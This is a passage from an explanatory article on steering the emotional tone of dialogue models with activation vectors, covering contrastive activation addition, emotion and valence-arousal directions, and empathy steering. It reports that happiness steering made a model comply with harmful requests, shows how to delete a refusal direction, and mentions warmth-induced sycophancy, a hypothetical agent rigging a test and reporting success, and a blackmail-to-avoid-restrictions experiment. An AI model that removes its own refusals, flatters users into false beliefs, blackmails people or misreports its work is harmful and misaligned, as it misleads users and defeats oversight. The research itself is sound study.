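# Emotion and empathy steering in dialogue models: can tone be changed without harming safety?

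## What does it mean to steer a model's emotional tone?

Emotion steering changes how a language model sounds by altering the numbers it computes as it produces each word, without changing the user's message or retraining the model. Researchers use it mostly on dialogue models, which are trained to converse with users. They look for a pattern in these numbers that goes with an emotional quality, such as joy or gratitude, and add more of that pattern while the model writes. The reply then usually sounds happier, sadder, or kinder. As an unintended effect, a model with a more cheerful tone may also agree with a false statement it would otherwise have corrected, or help with a dangerous request it would otherwise have declined.

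### One message, three replies

Suppose a user writes: "My father had a heart attack last year and I'm scared he'll have another when I'm alone with him. At least I know that coughing hard stops one." The belief is false. A dialogue model could answer in several ways:

- Cold and correct: "Coughing does not stop a heart attack. Call an ambulance."
- Warm and correct: "That sounds frightening, and after last year you must be watching him all the time. Coughing won't stop a heart attack, though, so call an ambulance at the first symptoms. Have his doctors told you what to look for?"
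- Warm and wrong: "He's lucky to have someone so caring! You're right that coughing can help, so keep it in mind and try not to worry."

These replies are invented, but the warm and wrong one is close to a real model's answer. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), which summarizes experiments on five models, includes an example from a model with extra training for warmth. The model answers a question about coughing and heart attacks with "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

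Warmth is a caring, friendly and validating manner of speaking. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), writing in *Nature*, define a warm model as one whose output leads users to infer good intentions. They take the idea from social psychology, which treats judging whether someone means to help or harm as a basic part of how people assess each other. In text, warmth shows in informal wording, inclusive pronouns and validating phrases. The two warm replies above share this tone but contradict each other about coughing.

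Empathy is narrower. Here it means empathy expressed in words, which requires no view on whether a model feels anything. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme called EPITOME, which scores three parts of supportive empathy from 0 to 2. Emotional reactions acknowledge a feeling ("That sounds frightening"). Interpretations show an understanding of the person's situation ("you must be watching him all the time"). Explorations invite the person to say more ("Have his doctors told you…?"). The warm and correct reply does all three, while the warm and wrong one is friendly but shows hardly any empathy, since it praises the user and hurries past the fear.

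Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising a user when accuracy calls for something else. Ibrahim and colleagues measure it by adding a mistaken belief to a factual question, such as suggesting London when asking for the capital of France, and counting how often the model agrees. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser test, counting how often a model's answers to opinion surveys match the opinion the user has just stated. Agreeing with a user's politics isn't a factual error like naming London as the capital of France, so the two kinds of score should be interpreted separately.

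### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers. Alpaca-7B, an older model, uses 4,096 numbers per token. The numbers at any layer are called the model's activations.

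Each layer reads the list, does a calculation, and adds the result to what was already there. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and starts again. Since each layer works by adding to a shared total, a researcher with access to the model's internals can add to it too.

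The choice of what to add depends on the linear representation hypothesis. A list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space. According to the hypothesis, models tend to represent a property of text, such as how positive it is, as a direction, so activations that lie further along the arrow indicate more of the property.

### Making a steering vector and adding it

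The usual recipe is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. Researchers run the model on examples that show a trait and on examples that lack it, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(with trait) − mean(without trait)

A toy model might represent each token with only two numbers. Two warm replies give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two neutral replies give (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average (1, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1).

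To steer, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to the activations h while the model writes:

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α is the steering strength. If h is (2, 5) and α is 0.5, the steered activations are (2, 5) + (1.5, 0.5) = (3.5, 5.5). A negative α shifts the activations in the opposite direction, so α = −0.5 gives (0.5, 4.5) and should make the reply colder.

The quality of the vector depends on the examples. Panickssery and colleagues used pairs of multiple-choice questions that were identical except for the final answer letter, so the subtraction cancelled out most of what was irrelevant to the trait. Ha and colleagues instead compared 100 supportive replies with 100 unsupportive replies to different people. Their text is more natural, but the contrast is less controlled.

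Researchers then choose the layer and strength by trial. Middle layers tend to work best, such as layer 13 in the smaller Llama 2 model that Panickssery and colleagues tested and layer 15 in all three models that Ha and colleagues tested. In one Llama 2 example, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With a sycophancy vector at strength 2, the model calls this a great idea, and at −2 it explains why the diet is unhealthy. Much larger strengths reduced the quality of the text.

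Steering strengths have no common scale across models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) settled on a strength of 100 for one of Google's Gemma models and 2.5 for a Llama model when steering toward refusal. The formula also fails to account for how much of the trait is already present, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes. It adds the same amount to a reply that was already going to be gentle as to a curt one, so a fixed α does not produce a fixed level of warmth.

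### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Developers have two older ways to change a model's tone. They can give it an instruction such as "be warm and supportive", or they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples.

| Method | What it changes | What it takes to apply | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model reads | A written instruction, which the model processes in every conversation | Delete the instruction |
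| Fine-tuning | The model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its calculations | Example replies and a training run | Return to a saved copy of the old weights |
| Steering | The activations, during generation only | Contrasting examples and access to the model's internals | Set α to zero |

Ordinary users of commercial chatbots can only prompt them, because steering requires access to the model's internals. For anyone with that access, steering takes little computing. Panickssery and colleagues needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to make a vector, compared with ten minutes on two to fine-tune on 1,000 examples. Collecting examples can take more effort than the computing. To fine-tune for warmth, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher assembled 3,667 pairs of messages and rewrote every model reply to be warmer while keeping its content (*Training language models to be warm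 and empathetic makes them less reliable*, 2025, the first version of the *Nature* paper).

Steering controls some traits better than a prompt does, and others worse. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that the larger of two Llama 2 models gave to answers showing a behaviour. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, the score was 0.57 at baseline, 0.79 with a prompt, 0.83 with a steering vector and 0.93 with both. For refusal, the prompt alone did best, at 0.95 against 0.86 for the vector. The sycophancy vector failed to raise the score on this test, which went from 0.63 to 0.60, but it did work on open-ended questions. The models date from 2023, and current ones probably follow written instructions about tone more closely.

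### Valence, arousal and refusal

Psychologists often place emotions on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Joy and gratitude have high valence, while grief has low valence. Excitement and anger both have high arousal, but only excitement is pleasant. Sun and colleagues found that the emotion directions in three dialogue models form a rough circle on these two axes, similar to psychologists' maps of human emotion.

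Models should refuse some requests, such as one for help with killing someone. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. *XSTest* (2023), a standard test for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the approach to longer conversations and counts partial refusals separately. Researchers report refusal rates on both safe and unsafe prompts because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the unsafe ones.

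The refusal direction comes from the same subtraction as any steering vector, with harmful requests on one side and harmless ones on the other. Adding it makes a model decline more. Researchers can also delete it from the activations, using a version r of the direction scaled to length 1:

h′ = h − (h · r)r

The dot product h · r measures how far h lies along r, and is computed by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. With h = (2, 5) and r = (−0.8, 0.6), it is −1.6 + 3 = 1.4. Deleting h's component along r leaves (3.12, 4.16).

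Speaking of a single refusal direction is a simplification. Joad and colleagues computed eleven, from requests that models decline for different reasons, such as danger, missing information or a lack of the needed ability. Many of these pointed in clearly different directions, but adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often.

### Why adding one direction can disturb others

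The two-number model shows the simplest way that steering for warmth can also change refusal. Adding its warmth vector, (3, 1), at strength 0.5 moves h from (2, 5) to (3.5, 5.5). This lowers the activation along the refusal direction r from 1.4 to 0.5, because the warmth vector points partly away from r. Only a vector at right angles to r would have left that value unchanged.

The two sets of examples can also differ in more than the intended trait, and subtraction keeps every average difference between them. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warm language in human writing often comes with a reluctance to contradict people. If so, a vector computed from warm and neutral text would contain some of that reluctance, even if the researchers labelled the warmth carefully.

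Even steering directions at right angles can interfere with each other when the model generates text. Ha and colleagues found that the directions for acknowledging feelings and for asking questions barely overlapped, yet steering toward questions reduced acknowledgement in all three models. They tentatively suggest that the questions took up space in the reply. Sun and colleagues point to vocabulary instead. Words typical of refusals, such as "can't", lie toward the unpleasant, low-arousal side of the emotional map, so steering along that map changes how likely the model is to produce them. Abdullah and Mahajani report in *Steering smarter* that deliberately combining vectors causes similar problems, as adding a safety vector to a formality vector often fails to produce text that is both safe and formal.

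### Early history, 2023 to 2024

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a vector from a single pair of prompts by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the model steered with this vector wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

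Two months later, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, asked whether models store positive and negative feeling along a single direction. Five different methods for finding such a direction in small models gave similar answers. When they removed it, a model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at judging whether movie reviews were favourable, which is good evidence that the model was using it. One direction may still not be enough, and *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether the representation also varies with how a text uses the sentiment.

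In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues (2023) extended steering from sentiment to six separate emotions, and from text-continuation models to a dialogue model. Steering the model toward happiness made its replies gushing and made it comply with harmful requests it had previously refused.

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, applied the method to sentiment, emotions and Shakespearean English. To build each vector, they subtracted the average for all other styles from the average for the target style. Answers to questions with room for opinion clearly changed in tone, while answers to questions like "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" stayed mostly neutral. This is mildly reassuring about accuracy, but they scored the answers for sentiment, and the prompts contained no false beliefs for the model to agree with. At high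 strengths the model sometimes wrote nonsense. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) later tested the same kind of vector with human judges.

### Three safety questions

"Without harming safety" can refer to at least three things, including accuracy toward the user (whether the model still corrects the belief about coughing) and refusal of harmful requests, ideally without more over-refusal. Changing a model's tone can harm one of these without harming the other, so they need separate tests. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained made more factual errors than the originals and endorsed more false beliefs, but refused harmful requests at about the same rate. Steering with the happiness vector of Zou and colleagues, however, made the model comply with harmful requests.

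The remaining question is how a model behaves when it carries out tasks. Dialogue models increasingly work as agents that write and run code or send messages with little supervision. A model that cannot get its program to pass a test might admit this, or it might rig the test and report success. Either report could be warm or cold, so a researcher would have to check the code to know whether the model had rigged the test.

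## Where are emotion concepts found inside a model?

Language models represent emotion concepts as directions in the residual stream. Researchers can find these directions in almost every layer, but those in the middle and later layers are most closely connected to what the model writes next. In the most detailed study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found 171 of these directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each becomes active where its emotion is relevant to the current passage, and the researchers found no sign of a mood that persists through a conversation. Open models contain similar directions, although adding one to the activations does not always change the reply.

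### Extracting 171 emotion vectors

The method extends the subtraction behind a warmth vector to many emotions at once:

1. The researchers drew up a list of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one-paragraph stories in which a character feels each emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. This came to 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the emotion had to come across through events, actions and dialogue.
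3. The researchers ran the model on every story and averaged its activations from the 50th token onward, since the emotion might not be clear before then.
4. They averaged the results for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all emotions. This cancels what the stories share, such as being short fiction.
5. They removed components that also appear in emotionally neutral text.

The last step removes some principal components from the emotion vectors. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Sofroniew and colleagues computed these components for neutral transcripts and took the top ones, enough to explain half of the variation. They then removed them from every emotion vector, using the same formula that deletes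 a refusal direction from the activations. They report that their main findings also hold without this step. For most experiments, they used vectors from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The first check was to pass the vectors through the model's final stage, which converts activations into token probabilities. The "desperate" vector raised the probability of "urgent" and "bankrupt", and the "sad" vector raised the probability of "grief", "tears" and "lonely".

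### Vocabulary or meaning?

A story about grief may contain "funeral" and "tears" even if the word "grief" never appears, so a vector computed from it might record little more than vocabulary. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much information vocabulary alone provides. The test used static word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Averaging these lists over a story discards word order and context.

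Anthropic has not released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions from an independent replication with the same prompt. On topics held back for testing, the averaged lists identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. Even the fixed list for the emotion word alone, without any stories, identified 28% to 33%. Banning the emotion word from the stories therefore doesn't rule out an explanation based on vocabulary.

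The dose test is harder to explain that way. Sofroniew and colleagues used the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only X, from a safe amount to a dangerous one. The activations along the emotion vectors changed with the dose. A large number is alarming only in combination with the drug and the unit, and an average of fixed word lists cannot represent that combination. Barenholtz, who is sceptical of much of the other evidence, also considers graded tests like this one and steering experiments the most likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

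### Early and late layers

A second Tylenol message shows that the model combines the dose with its context in later layers. The user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. At the digit that differs, the early layers showed no clear difference in emotion between the two versions. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 mg, and the gap was largest just before the reply. The user sounds cheerful in both versions, so this activation reflects the danger of the situation rather than the feeling the user expresses.

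Other pairs of messages showed the same progression. In one pair, a user says that their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. Activations in the early layers differed at "hard" and "good" but hardly at all during the description of the party, while those in the late layers still differed there. Negation also takes several layers to resolve. At the emotion word itself, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion activated its vector about equally in the early layers, but by the late layers the activation for the negated version had dropped close to zero. When a message described two people with different emotions and later referred to one of them as "her", the late layers reactivated the vector for that person's emotion.

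Early layers therefore hold something like the emotional connotation of each word, and later layers hold the emotion that the context calls for. The 171 vectors keep nearly the same arrangement relative to each other from the early-middle layers onward, with fear close to anxiety and far from joy. Finding this arrangement at a layer therefore doesn't guarantee that the layer reflects the context.

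### The token just before the reply

In Claude's conversation format, the last token before a reply is the colon after the word "Assistant". Sofroniew and colleagues suspected that the activations at this point already contain the emotional tone of the coming reply. To separate that tone from the user's feelings, they wrote eight messages in which the two should differ. For instance, one user is unconcerned about weeks of sharp chest pains, and another has just put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency.

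Emotion vectors were measured at the end of the user's message, at the colon just before the reply, and over the first 20 tokens of the reply. Readings at the colon had a correlation of r = 0.87 with those in the reply, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. The "loving" vector became more active at the colon in all eight cases, whether the user was angry, anxious or bored.

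The sample was only eight messages, and the researchers measured the reply's emotion with the same vectors instead of asking human readers. The result still suggests a plausible way for a caring tone to begin, in which the activations move from the user's emotion toward one suited to the answer before the first word of the reply appears.

### A local emotion, not a lasting mood

The evidence suggests that emotion vectors mostly encode the emotion relevant to the current phrase or the next one, rather than the ongoing emotional state of the Assistant, the character that the model plays in a conversation. In one transcript, a user asks about a contract they have forgotten to attach. Activation of the "surprised" vector is low during the request, then rises sharply on the tokens in the model's reasoning that state there is no file.

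The vectors are not specific to the Assistant. The researchers generated dialogues in which a human and an AI have different emotions, and computed separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. The vector for the human's sadness during the human's turns closely matched the one for the Assistant's sadness during the Assistant's turns. But the vector for the current speaker's sadness was almost at right angles to the one for the other speaker's sadness. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same result. The model seems to represent the current speaker's sadness separately from the listener's, whoever the speakers are. The vectors from the stories resemble those for the current speaker, so adding the "sad" vector should make a reply sound sad, which is different from making it suitable for a sad user.

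Sofroniew and colleagues then searched directly for a lasting emotional state. They created dialogues in which a character has a stated emotion but may express it, hide it, or talk about something else. They trained a classifier on these dialogues to identify the emotion from the activations at any point in the character's turns. Guessing among the 15 emotions would be right 7% of the time. The classifier scored 76% when the character hid the emotion, and 39% when the character discussed a neutral topic.

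These high scores did not carry over to ordinary text. On a large collection of natural documents, the classifier's activations were weak, and the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

The search covered only states that a single direction could reveal. A model may not need to carry a character's emotion along the whole time, because its attention mechanism gives each new token access to stored information about all the earlier ones, so it can retrieve the emotion when the text calls for it. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, also contrasts Claude with living things, in which emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation. In Claude, the vectors change the output without any such reorganisation.

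Locality also makes steering somewhat artificial. In ordinary text, an emotion vector's activation rises and falls from phrase to phrase. Steering usually adds the same amount of the vector at every token, which produces the constant mood that the researchers looked for but did not find in the unsteered model.

### The valence and arousal axes

Sofroniew and colleagues computed the principal components of the 171 vectors. The first component, which explained 26% of the variation, ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. The second, which explained 15%, ran roughly from calm to activated ones. For the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of human ratings, the components correlated with those ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. The researchers were not surprised, because they expected even simple word embeddings to give a similar map.

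Sun and colleagues set out to find the two axes so that they could steer along them. They started from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled as neutral or with one or more of 27 emotions. For each emotion, they took the comments with only that label, averaged the activations at the last token, and subtracted the average for neutral comments. This gave 27 vectors per layer. They also asked the model to rate each emotion word for valence and arousal on a scale from −1 to 1.

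The next task was to find a direction in activation space that matched the ratings. They reduced each emotion vector to its positions on the top few principal components, written z. Ridge regression then looks for weights β that make the weighted sum z · β as close as possible to the emotion's rating y, by minimising

Σ (z · β − y)² + λ‖β‖²

The sum runs over the 27 emotions. The second term penalises large weights, because with so few emotions a formula with extreme weights could fit the ratings by chance. Multiplying the components by their weights and adding them up gives the valence axis. A second regression gives the arousal axis, which is then adjusted together with the valence axis so that the two are at right angles.

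In Llama 3.1 8B, the first principal component correlated strongly with the valence ratings (r = 0.89), but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. Combining components raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. The emotion vectors therefore differ mainly in valence, while information about arousal is spread across several smaller components.

The 27 vectors form a loose ring on these axes. The standard deviation of their distances from the centre was about a quarter of the average distance in Llama, and about a third in two Qwen models.

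Gratitude belongs on the pleasant side of this ring. Llama rated the word at 0.78 for valence and 0.42 for arousal:

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Gratitude | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Caring | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Relief | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Sadness | −0.80 | −0.60 |

The average arousal rating over all 27 words is about 0.51, so gratitude is slightly calmer than a typical emotion on the list and much calmer than joy. Sun and colleagues used these word ratings to fit the axes, and the vector from grateful comments may not land in exactly the same place. The difference between gratitude and joy could matter for safety, because steering toward higher arousal made the models refuse less and agree with users more.

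#### What the human word ratings add

The fit to 27 emotion words is weak evidence that the axes work for anything else, so Sun and colleagues placed 44,728 English words on them and compared the positions with human ratings. The best correlations were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Squaring these shows that the axes account for about 50% of the variation in human ratings of valence and about 5% for arousal.

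Even the second correlation is certainly not due to chance, given so many words, but it is too weak to predict how arousing people find a given word. Sun and colleagues attribute this weakness to the lack of context. Most people would agree that "gift" is pleasant, whereas "meeting" could be dull or frantic depending on the situation. The higher figure from Claude, 0.66, fits this explanation, since those vectors came from whole stories. But that figure also came from only 45 words, all names of emotions, which are easier to place on a scale of arousal than words in general.

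The arousal axis also seems less well defined in another comparison. Sun and colleagues refitted the axes to human ratings instead of the model's own. The new valence axis was almost the same as the old one, with a cosine similarity above 0.90 at every layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.) For arousal, the similarity was above 0.65.

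Steering along the arousal axis worked in both directions, but more strongly upward than downward. On an automatically scored 1-to-5 scale, steering up raised the text's arousal by 0.50, while steering down lowered it by only 0.16. Steering valence in either direction also raised arousal, since very pleasant and very unpleasant language both tend to sound intense. A developer who wants a warm but calm model would have to watch for this rise in arousal.

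### Replications in open models

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, mapped emotions in Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B. They trained a classifier on the models' activations to distinguish each pair of emotions, and used its accuracy as the distance between the two, so emotions it often confused ended up close together. The resulting maps matched human valence and arousal ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and 34 of Llama's 80.

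Choi and Weber's maps look like a V rather than a ring. Neutral text sits at the point, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other, and arousal increases with distance from the point. The studies may disagree partly because they used different emotions and methods. Choi and Weber included neutral text as its own category, whereas Sun and colleagues subtracted it and fitted their axes to ratings. Valence is the clearest dimension in both shapes, but neither shape is exact enough to establish the true geometry.

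The closest replication of Anthropic's work is *Gemotions*, an informal project on Google's Gemma 4 31B. It used the same 171 emotions, with 1,000 stories for each, but a Gemini model wrote the stories and Gemma only processed them. At all 11 layers it examined, the first component was valence, which explained 32% to 39% of the variation. Vectors for near-synonyms were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.966 between "grateful" and "thankful".

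The second component separated hostile emotions such as "vindictive" and "stubborn" from tranquil ones such as "serene" and "nostalgic", which does not clearly match arousal. The project also repeated one of Anthropic's steering experiments, in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid restrictions. The blackmail rate was 86% without steering, 89% when the model was steered towards desperation and 82% when it was steered towards calm. With 100 trials per condition, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The replication is therefore much stronger evidence for how the model organises emotions than for their effect on behaviour.

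### Neurons, attention heads and features

A direction in the residual stream is the sum of many small contributions, and some researchers have looked for the parts of the model that produce them. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, followed by a network of thousands of neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream whenever it is active.

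Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, traced six emotions to components inside Llama 3.2 3B. They wrote 480 short descriptions of everyday events with good, neutral or bad outcomes, and told the model to respond to each event once in each emotion: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. They then subtracted the average over an event's six versions from each version to get a vector for each emotion.

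One study scored each neuron by multiplying its activity by how closely its own vector matched the emotion vector. It tested attention heads by switching them off one at a time and measuring how far the activations moved back along the emotion vector. A few components accounted for most of the effect. Switching off the top two to four neurons in every layer caused a sharp drop, and extending this to 128 neurons added comparatively little. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

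This test is only partly independent, because Wang and colleagues chose the neurons for their contribution to the emotion vector and then measured the loss along that same vector. Changes in the text are better evidence. For each emotion, they assembled an "emotion circuit" of about 560 neurons and heads across all layers and boosted its activity without giving the model any emotional instruction. A GPT-4o-mini judge found the intended emotion in 99.65% of replies, compared with 91% for a steering vector and 99% for a plain instruction. Surprise, at 68%, was the main emotion that lowered the steering vector's average. Boosting the circuits is therefore enough to produce an emotional style, but in this model it worked hardly better than a plain instruction.

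The circuits for different emotions shared about 45% of their attention heads but, on average, only about 6% of their neurons. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that shared heads pass emotional context along and that separate neurons produce the specific emotions. The evidence on heads is weaker in their second model, Qwen2.5 7B, where switching off one random head per layer reduced the emotion scores about as much as switching off the top-ranked one.

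Sparse autoencoders can find emotional directions without researchers choosing the emotions first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions, called features. Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites 2024 work by Templeton and colleagues that found thousands of features with emotional, social and moral content. These features suggest that emotional directions are not just a product of the story-writing method, but researchers cannot tell from the passages alone how a feature affects a reply.

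### Why an accurate probe may fail to steer

A probe is a simple classifier or projection that reads a property from a model's activations. In Claude, probe readings for emotions agreed well with the effects of steering. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher. Adding that vector while the model processed an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that best predicted the model's preferences also tended to change them most when added (r = 0.85).

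Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, got a very different result for empathy in three small open models. Directions for acknowledging feelings separated more empathetic from less empathetic exchanges in all three, even after a correction for surface wording. But adding them raised an automatic score for acknowledging feelings by only a fraction of the gap between the models' ordinary replies to emotional and to neutral messages: 26% in Qwen, 8% in Llama and 4% in Gemma. In Gemma, tripling the highest strength changed the text more, but the score levelled off and then fell back.

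One possible reason is that the model does not use the information that the probe reads. *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out that a readable direction may be present in the activations without any causal connection to the output.

An emotion direction may also contain information unrelated to emotion. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, computed vectors for eight emotions in two small Qwen models, with and without removing components found in neutral text. Removing them made hardly any difference to reading the sentiment of tweets. In the larger model, a probe was right 90.7% of the time with the raw vectors and 90.1% with the cleaned ones. The effect on steering was much larger. To test it, they added a valence direction, made by subtracting the unpleasant emotions from the pleasant ones, and measured how far the model's answer shifted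 between "negative" and "positive". At the highest strength, the cleaned direction shifted it by 1.21 and the raw one by 0.28, less than the 0.59 from the best of 50 random directions.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (a, b), where a represents pleasantness and b represents something irrelevant, such as formality. The raw "happy" vector is (1, 5) and the raw "sad" vector is (−1, 1), so the happy score is a + 5b and the sad score is −a + b. A probe that can weigh the scores freely will learn to compute happy − 5 × sad, which equals 6a and so measures pleasantness alone. Steering instead uses the fixed valence direction, (1, 5) − (−1, 1) = (2, 4), which raises formality twice as much as pleasantness. Deleting the irrelevant component leaves (2, 0), which changes only pleasantness.

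A third possibility is that a "sad" direction computed from users' messages captures how the model understands sadness, which may have little to do with how it expresses sadness. Jisun tested a version of this idea by computing a direction for showing understanding of the user's situation, using activations from the model's own replies. This direction was nearly at right angles to the one computed as the model read users' messages, but steering with it also had no large effect, so the mismatch between reading and replying cannot be the whole explanation.

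Models also differ in ways that nobody has explained. In Qwen2.5 7B, the steering vectors of Wang and colleagues produced happiness and surprise in over 92% of replies, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust in fewer than 5%. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that safety training makes the model resistant to negative emotions. This explanation does not fit well with their other results. A written instruction produced all four negative emotions in at least 87% of replies, and a strongly boosted circuit produced disgust in every reply, though anger in only 18%. The model could clearly express these emotions, so the vectors may have failed because of where and how strongly they were applied. Sun and colleagues needed steering strengths about seven times as large in the newer Qwen3 models as in Llama to change behaviour by a comparable amount.

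Finally, a vector can shift a model's probabilities in the intended direction, but too little to change what the model writes. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) steered models that name the emotion in a photograph of a face. The disgust vector made "disgust" more probable on average, but it became the model's answer for only 32 of 3,500 images.

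## Can steering make replies more empathetic or grateful?

Steering can make a model's replies score higher for empathy, but the gains in comfort are small, and a written instruction often has a larger effect. Human readers notice when steering adds joy, fear or disgust to a text. The evidence on gratitude is indirect, because it mostly comes from counting thank-yous in replies that researchers steered toward something else.

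### Three vectors for empathy

Ha and colleagues made a separate vector for each part of empathy in the EPITOME scheme: emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations. They used three open dialogue models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) and Reddit posts from people seeking support, with their replies. For each vector, they contrasted the activations at the last token of the reply in 100 exchanges where people had scored the reply 1 or 2 on that part with those in 100 exchanges where the reply scored 0.

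They then tried the vectors at every fourth layer. At layer 15, a strength of 1 raised the intended score for all three vectors in all three models. Steering was much less reliable at the last layer, where steering Mistral toward emotional reactions lowered its score for them from 1.03 to 0.01.

For the main test, each model answered 200 posts. A classifier trained on the human scores rated the replies from 0 to 2, and GPT-5-mini rated the same replies using the same instructions. The table gives the changes at strength 1, with the models in the order Llama, Qwen, Mistral:

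| Steering toward | Change in classifier score | Change in GPT-5-mini score |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | +0.080, +0.100, +0.120 | +0.135, +0.135, +0.225 |
| Interpretations | +0.320, +0.160, +0.350 | +0.030, −0.060, +0.085 |
| Explorations | +0.570, +0.120, +0.050 | +0.270, +0.105, +0.075 |

Emotional reactions, the part closest to comfort, rose only a little. Llama's score went from 0.86 to 0.94. Two repeats with new examples and new test posts gave similar gains (0.10 and 0.105), but a later test with another set of examples gave only 0.03, which could be chance. Making the models colder was easier, and a steering strength of −1 lowered emotional reactions by 0.215 to 0.290.

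The evidence on interpretations is weaker than the classifier scores suggest. The classifier gave Llama's unsteered replies an average of 0.46, while GPT-5-mini gave the same replies 1.875, close to the maximum. That left little room for improvement on GPT-5-mini's scale, and steering hardly changed the score. One example shows why the classifier may be too generous. A user describes lying on the grass on the way home and recommends time away from electronics. Steering Mistral toward interpretations raised the classifier's score for its reply from 0 to 2, but the steered reply mostly agrees with the user and praises nature, with very little about the user's own experience.

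No people rated the steered replies, so the study cannot show whether anyone would feel better understood. Ha and colleagues also removed all posts with keywords related to suicide or self-harm, because such posts often trigger refusals or stock safety messages. This made the comparison cleaner but excluded the users whom a bad reply could harm most, so the results do not show how a steered model would answer someone in danger.

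### When questions crowd out comfort

Steering Llama toward explorations at strength 1 raised its average exploration score from 0.15 to 0.72. The classifier nearly always scores explorations 0 or 2, so about 72 of the 200 replies contained a question that counted as an exploration, up from about 15.

The same vector lowered emotional reactions by 0.225, almost three times the 0.08 that Llama gained from the vector designed to increase them. Ha and colleagues did not test the two vectors together. If the effects simply added up, using both at strength 1 would produce more questions but 0.145 less acknowledgement of feelings than no steering.

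The trade-off is substantial in one model but slight in the other two, where emotional reactions fell by 0.04 (Mistral) and 0.015 (Qwen).

The angles between the vectors explain part of the pattern. A cosine similarity below zero means that two vectors point partly in opposite directions:

| Pair of vectors | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
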